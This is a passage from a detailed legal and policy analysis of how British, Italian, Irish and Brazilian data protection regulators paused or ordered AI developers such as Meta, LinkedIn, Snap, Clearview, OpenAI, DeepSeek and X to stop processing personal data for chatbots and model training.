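The pause delayed Meta's use of British posts by at least twelve weeks, counting from 26 June to the week when the new notifications began. The delay was probably longer, because Meta gave people time to object before it started using their posts.

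Meta still released its most capable model, Llama 3.1 405B, on 23 July 2024, 39 days into the pause. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called it the first frontier-level open source AI model. A ranking by the research group Epoch AI broadly supports that description. Its *Llama 3.1-405B* places the model second of the 67 that the group was tracking at the time of release, though it has since fallen to 169th of 248.

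The timing makes it very unlikely that the model needed the British posts. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers report that pre-training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the company used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip managed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is a realistic rate for that hardware, the calculation is:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.9 million seconds, or about 69 days.

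Even if Meta had spent no time on fine-tuning or testing, it would have had to start pre-training by 15 May, 69 days before the release. That was a week before it sent the first notices to users and six weeks before the new policy was due to take effect. The researchers also report that their pre-training sources contained knowledge only up to the end of 2023. The pause therefore affected material that Meta intended for later models.

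Llama 3.1's training data still included personal data. Much of the text came from the web. Meta removed websites with large amounts of personally identifiable information, but the rest must still have included many pages about named people, some of them British. The ICO's request covered only Facebook and Instagram user data, so it did not affect these pages. It also did not affect users in other countries, whose posts Meta still planned to train on, according to ITPro.

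Meta also delayed the launch of its chatbot, Meta AI, which had been available in the United States since 2023. In June 2024 Fratta announced that the company could not launch it in Europe for the time being, because without local information it would offer people a "second-rate experience". British users began to receive it on 9 October 2024 (Landi, 2024, *Meta AI tools come to UK for first time*), and it reached the EU in March 2025. In *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025), Meta blamed the EU's "complex regulatory system" for the delay.

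These dates don't fit Meta's explanation very well. The British launch came 26 days after Meta announced that it would resume training, and only about three weeks after it began notifying users. Meta can hardly have collected objections, trained a model on British posts and put the result into the chatbot in that time. In the EU, Meta launched the chatbot before it had begun training on EU users' posts. So the missing posts don't seem to be why Meta held the chatbot back. Meta may have wanted more legal certainty first, or it may have wanted regulators to see that their requests had drawbacks. ITPro raised the second possibility at the time, writing that the move might look like an attempt to call the EU's bluff. In its public statements, the ICO did not ask Meta to withhold the chatbot.

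In July, while both pauses were in force, Meta decided not to release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU but still planned to launch them in Britain. These models work with images, audio and video as well as text. Meta told Axios (*Scoop*, 2024) that it did not see the same regulatory uncertainty in Britain, even though the two data protection laws are almost identical. This was two months before the British pause ended, which suggests that Meta already expected a good outcome from its talks with the ICO.

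Meta's next generation of models, Llama 4, released in April 2025, was pre-trained partly on Facebook and Instagram posts. The *Meta Transparency Report*, a disclosure assessment by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes documentation in which Meta lists publicly shared posts and people's conversations with Meta AI among its sources. Meta does not break these down by country, so it is unclear whether British posts were included. If they were, the pause delayed their use but did not keep them out of Llama 4.

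### LinkedIn's longer suspension

A week after Meta's announcement, the ICO obtained a second halt, this time from LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft. According to delli Santi, LinkedIn had started using members' data to train generative AI in Britain and much of the rest of the world, but not in the EU. In the ICO's *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024), dated 20 September, Almond welcomed confirmation that LinkedIn had suspended this training on British users' information while it talked to the regulator. ITPro's *LinkedIn backtracks on AI training rules after user backlash* quotes LinkedIn as saying that it would not enable such training for Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) "until further notice".

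LinkedIn's reversal is better evidence of the ICO's influence than Meta's pause. LinkedIn had exempted the EU from the start but not Britain, and it changed its mind after the ICO raised concerns. Users had also complained loudly, so the ICO was not the only source of pressure. LinkedIn also stopped training that had apparently already begun, whereas Meta postponed a plan.

LinkedIn's suspension lasted over four times as long as Meta's. LinkedIn updated its terms on 17 September 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users’ Data* (2025) reported that it was resuming after nearly a year of discussions with regulators. The new terms applied from 3 November, more than 13 months after the suspension began. They also covered the EU, where the Irish regulator had negotiated its own changes.

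City AM's *LinkedIn to train AI on UK members’ profiles* reported that LinkedIn would use British members' profiles, posts, CVs and public activity by default, relying on legitimate interests. It excluded private messages and users under 18. Members could opt out of future use at any time, but data that LinkedIn had already used would remain in its models. Sifaoui, Naidu and Schneider (2025), in *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models*, compared the old and new privacy policies and found that the British version also allowed the company to use members' data to train, fine-tune and evaluate Microsoft's AI models. That version covered job postings and the videos that members create.

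The ICO updated its statement on 23 September 2025. LinkedIn had improved its explanations, made it simpler to opt out and given people longer to do so, almost exactly the changes the ICO had credited to Meta a year earlier. The ICO again left the decision to resume to the company and promised to monitor what followed. In October 2024, Delli Santi had correctly predicted that the suspension would be temporary and that the ICO would not stop LinkedIn from resuming.

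### How the ICO counted the pauses

In January 2026 the ICO presented its dealings with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta as an example of its impact. It said the changes would benefit the 18 million people it estimated use AI in Britain. This is an odd way to measure the effect of the two pauses, because the people with most at stake were those whose posts the companies wanted, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. Open Rights Group estimated that there were more than 50 million of them on Meta's services alone.

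The ICO's summary also suggests that the ICO gave neither company an enforcement notice. The summary lists the ICO's actions against Serco Leisure and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, as enforcement, but lists its work with generative AI developers as direct intervention.

Its claim that the changes stop processing until organisations can meet their legal obligations is harder to support. Both companies had resumed by then, so the claim implies that they had met those obligations. The ICO had expressly declined to say so about Meta, and had said only that its assessment of LinkedIn rested on the information then available. Meta made further commitments in 2026, but the ICO does not appear to have published a finding on whether Meta's training on British posts is lawful.

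## Two contested British orders: Snap's chatbot and Clearview's face database

In two cases that began before Meta's pause, the ICO went beyond requests. It sent Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat, a draft order that would have made its chatbot unavailable to British users, but the chatbot stayed online. It gave a final order to Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police and security agencies, and Clearview was still contesting it in 2026.

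### The draft order against My AI

Snap launched its chatbot, My AI, for paying Snapchat users on 27 February 2023 and opened it to all British users on 19 April. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT models. When someone types a question, Snap sends it to OpenAI with some of the person's earlier messages, their age group, their city (if they have shared their location) and Snap's instructions for the chatbot. The model writes an answer, which Snap checks against a list of terms before showing it. If the question suggests the person wants to buy something, Microsoft adds an advertisement.

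The ICO and Snap had a difficult start, judging by the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which closed the case. They met on 20 April 2023, the day after the chatbot's general release. The ICO then asked for Snap's data protection impact assessment, its written analysis of the risks, but Snap called it a "live document" and declined to share it at that stage. The ICO sent a formal information notice on 19 May and had received four successive unredacted versions by 5 June. It opened an investigation on 23 June and sent the preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October.

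Unusually, the ICO announced the order against Snap while it was still a draft. The order would have required Snap to stop processing British users' data for any purpose connected with My AI until it had written a new assessment and the ICO had confirmed in writing that the assessment met the legal requirements. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) explained that Snap would not have been able to offer the product in Britain in the meantime.

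### What was wrong with the assessment

An impact assessment has to describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had fallen short on all four. In early versions of its assessment, Snap did not clearly state how long it kept each kind of data or how it used conversations to choose advertisements. It did not properly consider how confiding in a chatbot might differ from typing into a search box, although users were already telling My AI things that revealed their ethnicity or sexual orientation. It rated risks with single words in a table, without giving reasons.

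The risk to teenagers was the most serious part of the case. In the seven weeks before the general release, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users were aged 13 to 17. Snap had written that the risks it identified would be "compounded" for this group, but the first two versions of its risk assessment included no extra protection for them. All four versions recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as high, and as "accepted". A controller that finds a high risk remaining after its precautions must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data, and Snap had not done so.

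The notice people saw when they first opened My AI had told them not to share confidential or sensitive information. In May 2023 Snap also moved this warning to a support page, and it did not explain why in its assessments.

The ICO expected Snap to consider risks beyond privacy in the narrow sense. It referred the company to a *Financial Times* article on unreliable AI answers, jobs and copyright, and to a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre that language models could make cyber criminals more capable. An assessment must cover risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which the ICO reads as all the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. This widens what a developer must write about more than it widens what the ICO may forbid, because the proposed order covered only the processing of personal data and depended on a breach of data protection law.

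### What Snap changed

Snap sent a fifth assessment on 22 November, 47 days after the preliminary notice. It set out each step that Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft performed, gave user numbers and retention periods, and rated seven risks with reasons. These included the risks that My AI would give biased or harmful answers and that teenagers would depend on it for emotional support and become isolated. For each risk, Snap also listed precautions it had considered and rejected. A separate part went through the 15 standards in the ICO's code on children's privacy.

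Snap made much smaller changes to the product. In December it introduced a revised opening notice, which again discouraged people from sharing sensitive information, and by February 2024 parents could turn My AI off on a teenager's account. Snap was already flagging to OpenAI's model when a user was under 18. The published decision gives no sign that Snap ever suspended the chatbot in Britain or changed the underlying model in response to the Commissioner's notice.

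After a hearing in December and a further round of questions, the ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024. It was satisfied with the fifth assessment, mainly because the analysis was much deeper, and concluded that it had no grounds for an order.

The ICO also accepted that the "high" rating for teenagers had been a mistake. A senior Snap executive gave a signed statement that the rating agreed in meetings in February 2023 was "medium", that the first assessment recorded it wrongly, and that the error was repeated unnoticed in the next three. The ICO remarked that Snap had described its process as careful, thorough and rigorous. The explanation cleared Snap of failing to consult the regulator, but it cast doubt on that description.

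### What the Snap decision left open

The law requires an impact assessment before the processing begins. Snap did not produce one that satisfied the ICO until almost nine months after launch. The ICO treated the lateness as a breach in its preliminary notice, but its final decision ruled on the assessment only as it stood on 22 November 2023. This follows from the rule that an enforcement notice has to remedy a failure, but it weakens the deterrent. A company could launch with an inadequate assessment, improve it when the ICO objects, and never receive an order. The ICO could still fine the company for the original breach, but it did not fine Snap. The ICO nevertheless told the industry in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) to deal with these risks before bringing products to market.

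The ICO did not examine whether Snap had a lawful basis for running My AI. Snap cited consent, contract and legitimate interests, and the ICO noted only that they now appeared in the assessment. It also declined to endorse some of Snap's conclusions, such as the claim that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with My AI than with other online services. A company can therefore pass this test with a thorough assessment even if its conclusions are wrong.

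The Snap case concerned a chatbot already in use and its paperwork. OpenAI appears in the decision as one of Snap's processors, answering queries on Snap's behalf. The ICO did not examine what data OpenAI had collected or how it had trained its models. If the order had become final, British users would have lost one way of talking to a GPT model, but the order would not have stopped OpenAI from training new models.

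Under the proposed condition for restarting, Snap could have waited longer for the ICO's confirmation than it spent writing the missing assessment. Snap wrote the fifth assessment in under seven weeks, but the ICO took a day less than six months to confirm that it was good enough. The hearing and follow-up questions took up some of that time, and the ICO might have worked faster if the chatbot had been switched off. Still, how soon a company under such an order could restart would depend on how quickly the regulator reviewed its assessment.

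### Clearview's database and the 2022 order

Clearview's software copies images from the public web, along with details such as the page address, any caption, and the name and description on a linked social media profile. It discards images without a face. An algorithm then converts each face into a list of numbers, called a facial vector, and stores similar faces close together. A client uploads a photograph and receives up to 120 matches, with links to the pages they came from. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images, and one estimate put its growth at 75 million images a day.

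These facts come from the first round of the litigation, as quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). Clearview is incorporated in Delaware and had no corporate presence in Britain when the ICO acted. A small number of British clients had tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020, making 721 searches. By 2022 its clients were in the United States and countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico, and all worked in law enforcement or national security.

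The ICO investigated Clearview jointly with the Australian privacy regulator. It first proposed a £17 million fine, according to Decision Marketing's *Red faces at ICO as Clearview AI overturns £7.5m fine*, but on 18 May 2022 it fined the company £7,552,800. On the same day, it issued an enforcement notice ordering Clearview to delete the data it had collected on UK residents and to stop scraping more (Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Wins Boost In Challenge of UK Data Privacy Fine* (2023) summarises the terms).

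The ICO found that Clearview had no lawful basis, did not meet the extra condition for special category data, had not told people what it was doing and had not carried out an impact assessment. SCL's *First-Tier Tribunal overturns fine of £7.5 million by ICO on Clearview AI* lists more practical complaints, including that Clearview had no process to stop it keeping data indefinitely and that people who asked whether they were in the database had to supply more personal information, including photos.

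An order like this would be serious for an AI developer that relies on the open web, because it covers both further collection and the data already held. It is also harder to obey than the order against Serco Leisure, because Serco had a list of its employees, while Clearview had billions of photographs and usually no record of where the people in them lived.

### Four years of argument about jurisdiction

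Clearview appealed on 29 June 2022, disputing the breaches and arguing that the ICO had no authority over it. The First-tier Tribunal dealt with the question of authority first. It held a three-day hearing in November 2022 and apologised for taking almost a year to rule.

Clearview won *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* in a First-tier Tribunal decision dated 17 October 2023. The tribunal accepted that the company's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, which is one of the tests for applying the UK GDPR to a foreign company. But the UK GDPR does not apply to foreign companies' processing in the course of activities that fell outside the scope of EU law before Britain left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020. The tribunal thought this exclusion covered Clearview's processing because its clients were foreign law enforcement and security bodies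 and their contractors.

A month later the ICO said it would seek permission to appeal. According to EIP's *Clearview AI victorious on a fact specific exemption*, the ICO argued that Clearview was itself processing British residents' data, and not purely for foreign law enforcement. The ICO did not get permission until 20 January 2025. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, sat for three days that June. Its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), gives the date of the ruling as 6 October 2025.

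The ICO won on three of its four grounds. The Upper Tribunal read the exclusion as a rule about the division of powers between the EU and its member states, which kept certain matters, such as national security, for themselves. On this reading, the exclusion did not concern foreign governments or the private companies that work for them. The interpretation came from Privacy International, a campaign group that the tribunal had allowed to join the case, rather than from the ICO.

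Clearview argued as a fallback that regulating it would interfere with foreign states. Everybody agreed that British data protection law could not regulate those states, but the judges did not accept that a private company selling to them shared their protection. The ICO's unsuccessful ground concerned the British trial of 2019 and 2020. It might have been a simple route to jurisdiction, but the ICO had not pursued it in its submissions to the first tribunal, and the judges would not fault that tribunal for overlooking it.

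The Upper Tribunal decided only that the ICO had the authority to fine Clearview. As RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026) points out, it left the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine and the findings should stand. Some reports made the result sound more final, including Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*, which described the fine as restored.

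That hearing may have to wait, because on 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). This was still the position in March 2026, when the law firm Ashfords published *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). By then almost four years had passed since the order, and no tribunal had decided whether Clearview's scraping broke British law. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled since.

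Slaughter and May's *London calling* says it is unsurprising that the ICO has more recently settled cases, including the one against Capita, to avoid such expensive appeals.

### When British law reaches a foreign company

The UK GDPR can apply to a company based abroad in three main ways. If the company has an establishment in Britain, such as an office, the law covers processing "in the context of the activities" of that establishment, wherever the computers are. If it has none, the law can still cover its processing of data about people in Britain when the processing relates to offering them goods or services, or to monitoring what they do in Britain.

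The ICO found that British data protection law applied to My AI even though Snap's American parent company made all the decisions about it and the British subsidiary only resold Snapchat. It was enough that Snap's local companies supported My AI with legal, policy and communications work. The ICO added that Snap was in any case offering a service to people in Britain. Snap accepted both points in its fifth assessment, so no court tested them.

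The test for offering services covers free services as well as paid ones. A website does not meet the test just because people in Britain can open it. The EU law's introductory text, which British tribunals use as a guide, lists signs that a company intends to serve a country's residents, such as prices in the local currency or references to customers there.

Clearview had no British customers left by 2022, so its case depended on whether people's behaviour was being monitored. The First-tier Tribunal decided that a description of someone's behaviour needs a verb. It counted where a person is, whom they are with and what they are carrying as behaviour, but not a name or hair colour. It found that Clearview's clients monitored people when they searched for this sort of information, but that Clearview itself did not, because turning faces into numbers and sorting them is a mathematical exercise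 that reveals nothing about what anyone has done.

The Upper Tribunal thought this was too narrow. The judges adopted the ICO's example of a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring people even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording so that somebody could. In the same way, a company can monitor behaviour by automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for later profiling, whether by itself or by someone else.

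The evidence included Clearview's material on one American man, which showed him with the same child at different times, performing music, holding a large amount of cash and carrying a handgun. It also included his police mugshots. Clearview had arranged this material before any client uploaded his photograph.

The judges thought that merely gathering information about people's behaviour was unlikely to amount to monitoring. They relied on the fact that Clearview also analysed the data and filed it by person.

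The judges also agreed with the lower tribunal that the law can apply to a company because its customers monitor people. Clearview objected that it could not know what its clients did with their results. The judges were not persuaded, because Clearview's own marketing sold the service as a tool for learning about people under investigation. Clearview's work was closely connected to its clients' monitoring because they could not have done it without the database, which Clearview had built for no other purpose.

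### What Clearview has stopped, deleted or paid

Clearview's appeal probably suspended the order, since there is no published evidence that the ICO marked it as urgent. For the two years between the tribunal rulings, there was no valid order. The Upper Tribunal then set aside the first ruling, so Clearview's appeal was undecided again. The Data Protection Act also prevents the ICO from recovering a fine until the appeals are over, so the £7.5 million is almost certainly still unpaid.

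It is not publicly clear whether Clearview has voluntarily deleted any British faces. It used to let UK residents apply individually to have it stop using their images. The First-tier Tribunal thought it inevitable that the database still included people in Britain, and that every search compared their faces with the one the client had uploaded.

Clearview has shown that it can exclude images linked to a particular place. On 4 May 2022, two weeks before the ICO's order, it reached a settlement over its activities in Illinois. It then blocked searches of photographs whose data placed them in the state, and stopped creating facial vectors from new ones. It also excluded images from servers with Illinois addresses and from websites with words like "Chicago" in their URLs.

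The method is crude. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images still carried location data from the camera. A British version would miss most holiday photos posted on an American social network, and would wrongly catch a tourist photographed outside Buckingham Palace. But it would be better than nothing, and it weakens any claim that a scraper cannot treat one territory differently from another.

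Even if the ICO wins every remaining appeal, it will have trouble collecting its fine from Clearview. When the ICO acted, Clearview had no corporate presence in Britain and no British clients, so there was little in the country for the regulator to inspect or seize. American courts generally do not enforce other governments' fines. The penalty for ignoring the order would be another fine, just as hard to collect. Regulators in Greece, Austria and the Netherlands have also issued decisions about Clearview, but the Upper Tribunal did not rely on them.

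### A foreign developer that sells a chatbot in Britain

Ashfords describes the first Clearview ruling as important for how AI companies can use personal data to train models. That is fair on jurisdiction, but the tribunals were looking at a searchable database of faces and did not have to consider the training of a general-purpose model.

If a company in California scrapes the web, trains a language model there and sells a chatbot to British subscribers for £20 a month, it is clearly offering them a service, so the UK GDPR covers what it does with their conversations. Snap's case suggests that having a London office that promotes the chatbot or deals with British regulators would also be enough for the UK GDPR to cover this.

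The law is harder to apply to the training data. The woman whose chemotherapy was reported in her local newspaper may never have used the chatbot, and the law refers to offering services to "such data subjects", which could mean the same people whose data the company is processing. The Upper Tribunal cited a Court of Appeal case, *Soriano*, for a wider reading, in which the person in the data and the person offered the service can be different. But the judge in *Soriano* said he assumed this because nobody had argued otherwise, so a developer could still contest it.

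The company could also argue that, when training starts, the new model is not on sale anywhere and that it may not have decided whether to release the model in Britain. This would be a reasonable argument for a start-up with no products, but it is much less convincing for a company that already has British subscribers and is training a replacement for the model they use.

The monitoring test seems to fit less well, despite the broad reading it received in Clearview's case. A developer collects a lot of information about what people have done, but it does not normally organise that information by person, and it usually aims to teach a model about language and the world. This is closer to merely gathering data, which the Upper Tribunal doubted would count as monitoring. A general-purpose model also lacks the single purpose that tied Clearview so closely to its clients, since most customers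 will use it for tasks such as writing emails or fixing code. The answer might be different if the developer marketed its model for vetting job applicants or investigating suspects, or kept an index that let customers retrieve everything it had scraped about a named person.

So this company's British business would be the safest basis for an order against it, and would also make the order easier to enforce. Clearview had no British income, so it could contest the ICO's authority for years without putting any at risk. A company with British subscribers, staff and bank accounts has something the regulator can reach. It could reduce that exposure by leaving the British market, which would also remove the strongest grounds for applying British law to its training. Whether it would leave depends on how much it values those customers compared with the data, and Britain is a modest share of a very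 large developer's market.

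## Orders and pauses in Italy, Ireland, Brazil and Germany

In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, banned OpenAI from processing data about people in Italy, and the company briefly switched ChatGPT off there. Regulators in Ireland, Brazil and Germany have since tried other ways of stopping AI training. The European cases depend on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which the UK GDPR is based, so they are the closest thing to a test of the Information Commissioner's power to stop processing.

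### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), which later fined OpenAI, the investigation began with press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The Garante's president issued a provisional ban on 30 March, acting alone under an urgency rule, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. The ban was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a regulator limit or ban processing temporarily or permanently.

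The ban took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain itself, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law. The Garante's main complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for gathering and storing personal data to train its models. It also objected that nothing kept children under 13 off the service, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023) reported.

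OpenAI blocked Italian users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, though he expected OpenAI to comply with all privacy laws (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023). The block stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations in Italy, but it did not remove the Italian news reports and forum posts already in the training data. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the ban and kept selling it outside Italy.

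The two sides came to terms quickly. OpenAI emailed on 3 April to offer a meeting, its managers spoke to the board by video on 5 April, and it asked the Garante to lift the ban in letters of 6 and 7 April. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban on conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, which come down to these:

- OpenAI had to publish an explanation of its training for everyone whose data it had used, including people who had never opened ChatGPT, and show users the notice before they signed up.
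- Users and non-users in Italy had to be able to object to the use of their data for training. They also had to be able to get false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, to have the data erased.
- OpenAI had to stop citing its contract with users as the basis for training on their data, and choose either consent or legitimate interests.
- It had to ask Italian users their age when the service came back, and send the Garante a plan for proper age checks by 31 May.
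- By 15 May it had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

The ban would end once OpenAI had met the first seven measures, which covered everything except the age-check plan and the campaign. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

OpenAI did some of this for people outside Italy too. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the company gave all European users a form to opt out of training. On 25 April it also gave users worldwide a setting that kept their chats out of training. The timing makes a connection to the Garante likely, though OpenAI didn't attribute the setting to it.

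The conditions were much weaker for scraped data. The requirement to choose a new lawful basis applied only to data from ChatGPT's users. For everyone else, the Garante required OpenAI to provide an explanation and a way to object. It let the service return without deciding whether the original scraping had been lawful, and none of its nine measures required OpenAI to withdraw or retrain a model.

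### The €15 million fine and the Rome court

The Garante continued its investigation after the ban ended. In a decision adopted on 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach and had not shown that it identified a lawful basis before it began training on personal data. OpenAI had also explained its processing badly, had no system for checking ages and had never properly run the campaign required in April 2023.

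OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period, which puts that revenue at about €750,000. The company therefore had little Italian revenue to lose when it switched ChatGPT off.

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the whole amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision, including the order to run a new campaign, because the Garante was no longer the right regulator when it made the decision.

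Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in one EU country answers to that country's regulator for processing that affects several countries. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an office on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had formally opened its case for a fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge, Damiana Colla, disagreed. Relying on a 2019 opinion by the EDPB, she held that a case must move to the main office's regulator if such an office appears before the final decision. She did not rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, including its arguments about lawful basis.

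*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, objects that this may leave nobody able to punish the early breaches. Ireland had no connection with OpenAI's conduct when it happened, and it is unclear how an office opened later could give the Irish regulator power over it. This seems a serious problem. The judge pointed out that other regulators had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland, but that does not show that Ireland has power over the earlier conduct. The Garante does not appear to have appealed.

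The ruling did not concern the 2023 ban. The judge also noted that under Article 66 of the GDPR, any national regulator can still take provisional measures for up to three months when it sees an urgent need to protect people, even against a company that answers to another country's regulator. The Italian regulator could therefore try to suspend ChatGPT again, but it would need the support of the other European regulators to keep the service off for longer.

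### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025, the Garante again used its power to limit processing, this time against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which had been downloaded millions of times in a few days. The Garante (2026) describes the order as a limit on their processing of Italian users' data. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them.

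OpenAI offered talks within days and restored its service in four weeks. DeepSeek did not negotiate in the same way, and the ban on it was still in force in March 2026, nearly fourteen months after it was imposed, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The length of an order therefore depends a good deal on how much the company wants to return.

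This is the longest of the bans, but it seems to have had no effect on DeepSeek's training. The company trains in China and released a stronger version of its R1 model in May 2025. It also publishes its models' weights, so an Italian business can download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own computers without sending data to either company named in the order.

About a dozen European regulators are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU office. *Establish, Then Escape?* warns that under the Rome ruling the company could open an office shortly before the first fine and thereby end all the pending cases.

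### Ireland's request to Meta

Many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes its Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead regulator for the EU. The DPC obtained its longest pause without using any legal power. On 14 June 2024 Meta agreed to postpone training on the public posts of adults in the EU, after what the DPC called "intensive engagement". Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model* adds that the regulator in Hamburg had supported the request for a pause. The EU pause lasted 347 days, until 27 May 2025. Britain's began the same day but ended in September 2024.

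During that time, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which arrived in December 2024. Meta meanwhile revised its plan. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the changes included clearer notices, a better way to object, the removal of identifying details from the data and filters on the model's output. The DPC also asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working.

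Under the final conditions, Meta still trained on adults' public posts, relied on legitimate interests and used the posts of everyone who did not object. The plan had also grown, because Meta now wanted to train on people's conversations with its chatbot. The Cross-Border Data Forum is therefore too generous in concluding that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal. However, removing names before training is a real improvement over a better objection form alone, because it also protects people who never hear about the training.

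Meta released its first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, more than seven weeks before it began using the EU posts. The pause kept the posts out of those models, but Meta still trained and released the models.

### Ireland's High Court case against X

X, formerly Twitter, gave no notice before it began using Europeans' public posts on 7 May 2024 to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. It did not start offering an opt-out until July, by which time it was too late to ask for a postponement.

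In August the DPC applied to the High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a judge suspend, restrict or prohibit processing if there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls this the first time a lead regulator had used such powers over AI. On 8 August X undertook to suspend its use of the posts, and on 4 September the case ended without a ruling when X agreed to make the undertaking permanent.

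The "permanent" undertaking that Ireland secured from X covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. It did not clearly prevent X from training on later posts under better conditions. It also did not stop xAI from releasing its next model, Grok-2, on 13 August, five days after X gave the undertaking.

In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X could lawfully train Grok on Europeans' public posts, which suggests that training on such posts had continued or resumed. It had opened another in September 2024 into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before training its PaLM 2 model. On 17 February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a third, about sexualised images of real people, including children, that X users had apparently made with Grok. The ICO is also investigating Grok. An inquiry can end in an order or a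 fine, but it doesn't stop processing while it runs. None of the DPC's three inquiries appears to have led to a published decision.

### Grok Bot and private messages

In November 2026 the DPC again used a request, asking X to stop training models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered while working for users. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relayed a report by Politico on 17 November. Gerke also described the halt as provisional in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*.

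An AI agent can expose people who have never dealt with the company. Suppose a woman emails her brother about her divorce, and he later connects an agent to his inbox to sort his bills. The agent can then read her email without her consent, and she is unlikely to look for an opt-out from a service she doesn't use.

On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission followed with a broader statement, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026). It announced that several global technology companies had planned to train on private messages reached through agents and similar tools, and had now committed not to. In its view, training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. Some companies also made commitments about special category data, such as health records, but talks about that data were continuing. The regulator did not name the companies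 or publish the commitments.

This goes further than most of the earlier halts because the companies agreed to stop using a kind of data and the regulator called its use unlawful, which the ICO has never done with Meta's training. But outsiders cannot yet check whether the companies are keeping their word.

The Irish approach relies heavily on conversations before launch. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary system of supervision, separate from its formal inquiries, that aims to change products before processing starts. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reported that the regulator believed this supervision had greatly improved compliance and expected more cases about agents. Outsiders don't see the plans that companies drop, so much of any effect would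 be invisible, and the regulator's account of its success is hard to test.

### Brazil's order with daily fines

Meta's new privacy policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024. On 2 July, the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the company to stop using personal data to train generative AI there. This was a preventive measure, a temporary order that the ANPD can issue before it finishes investigating if it sees a risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair.

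The ANPD had four preliminary objections. It doubted that legitimate interests was a suitable legal basis for the training, and thought Meta had explained the change poorly and made it too hard to object. It also worried that children's photographs and posts could end up in the training data.

Meta had five working days to prove that it had complied, and faced a fine of R$50,000, then about $9,000, for each day it did not comply. Its 2023 revenue was $134.9 billion, or about $9,000 every two seconds. If Meta had ignored the order from the first day until the ANPD lifted it, the daily fines would have totaled roughly half a million dollars. Meta seems to have obeyed less because of these fines than because it risked heavier penalties and a long conflict with the authorities in one of its largest markets.

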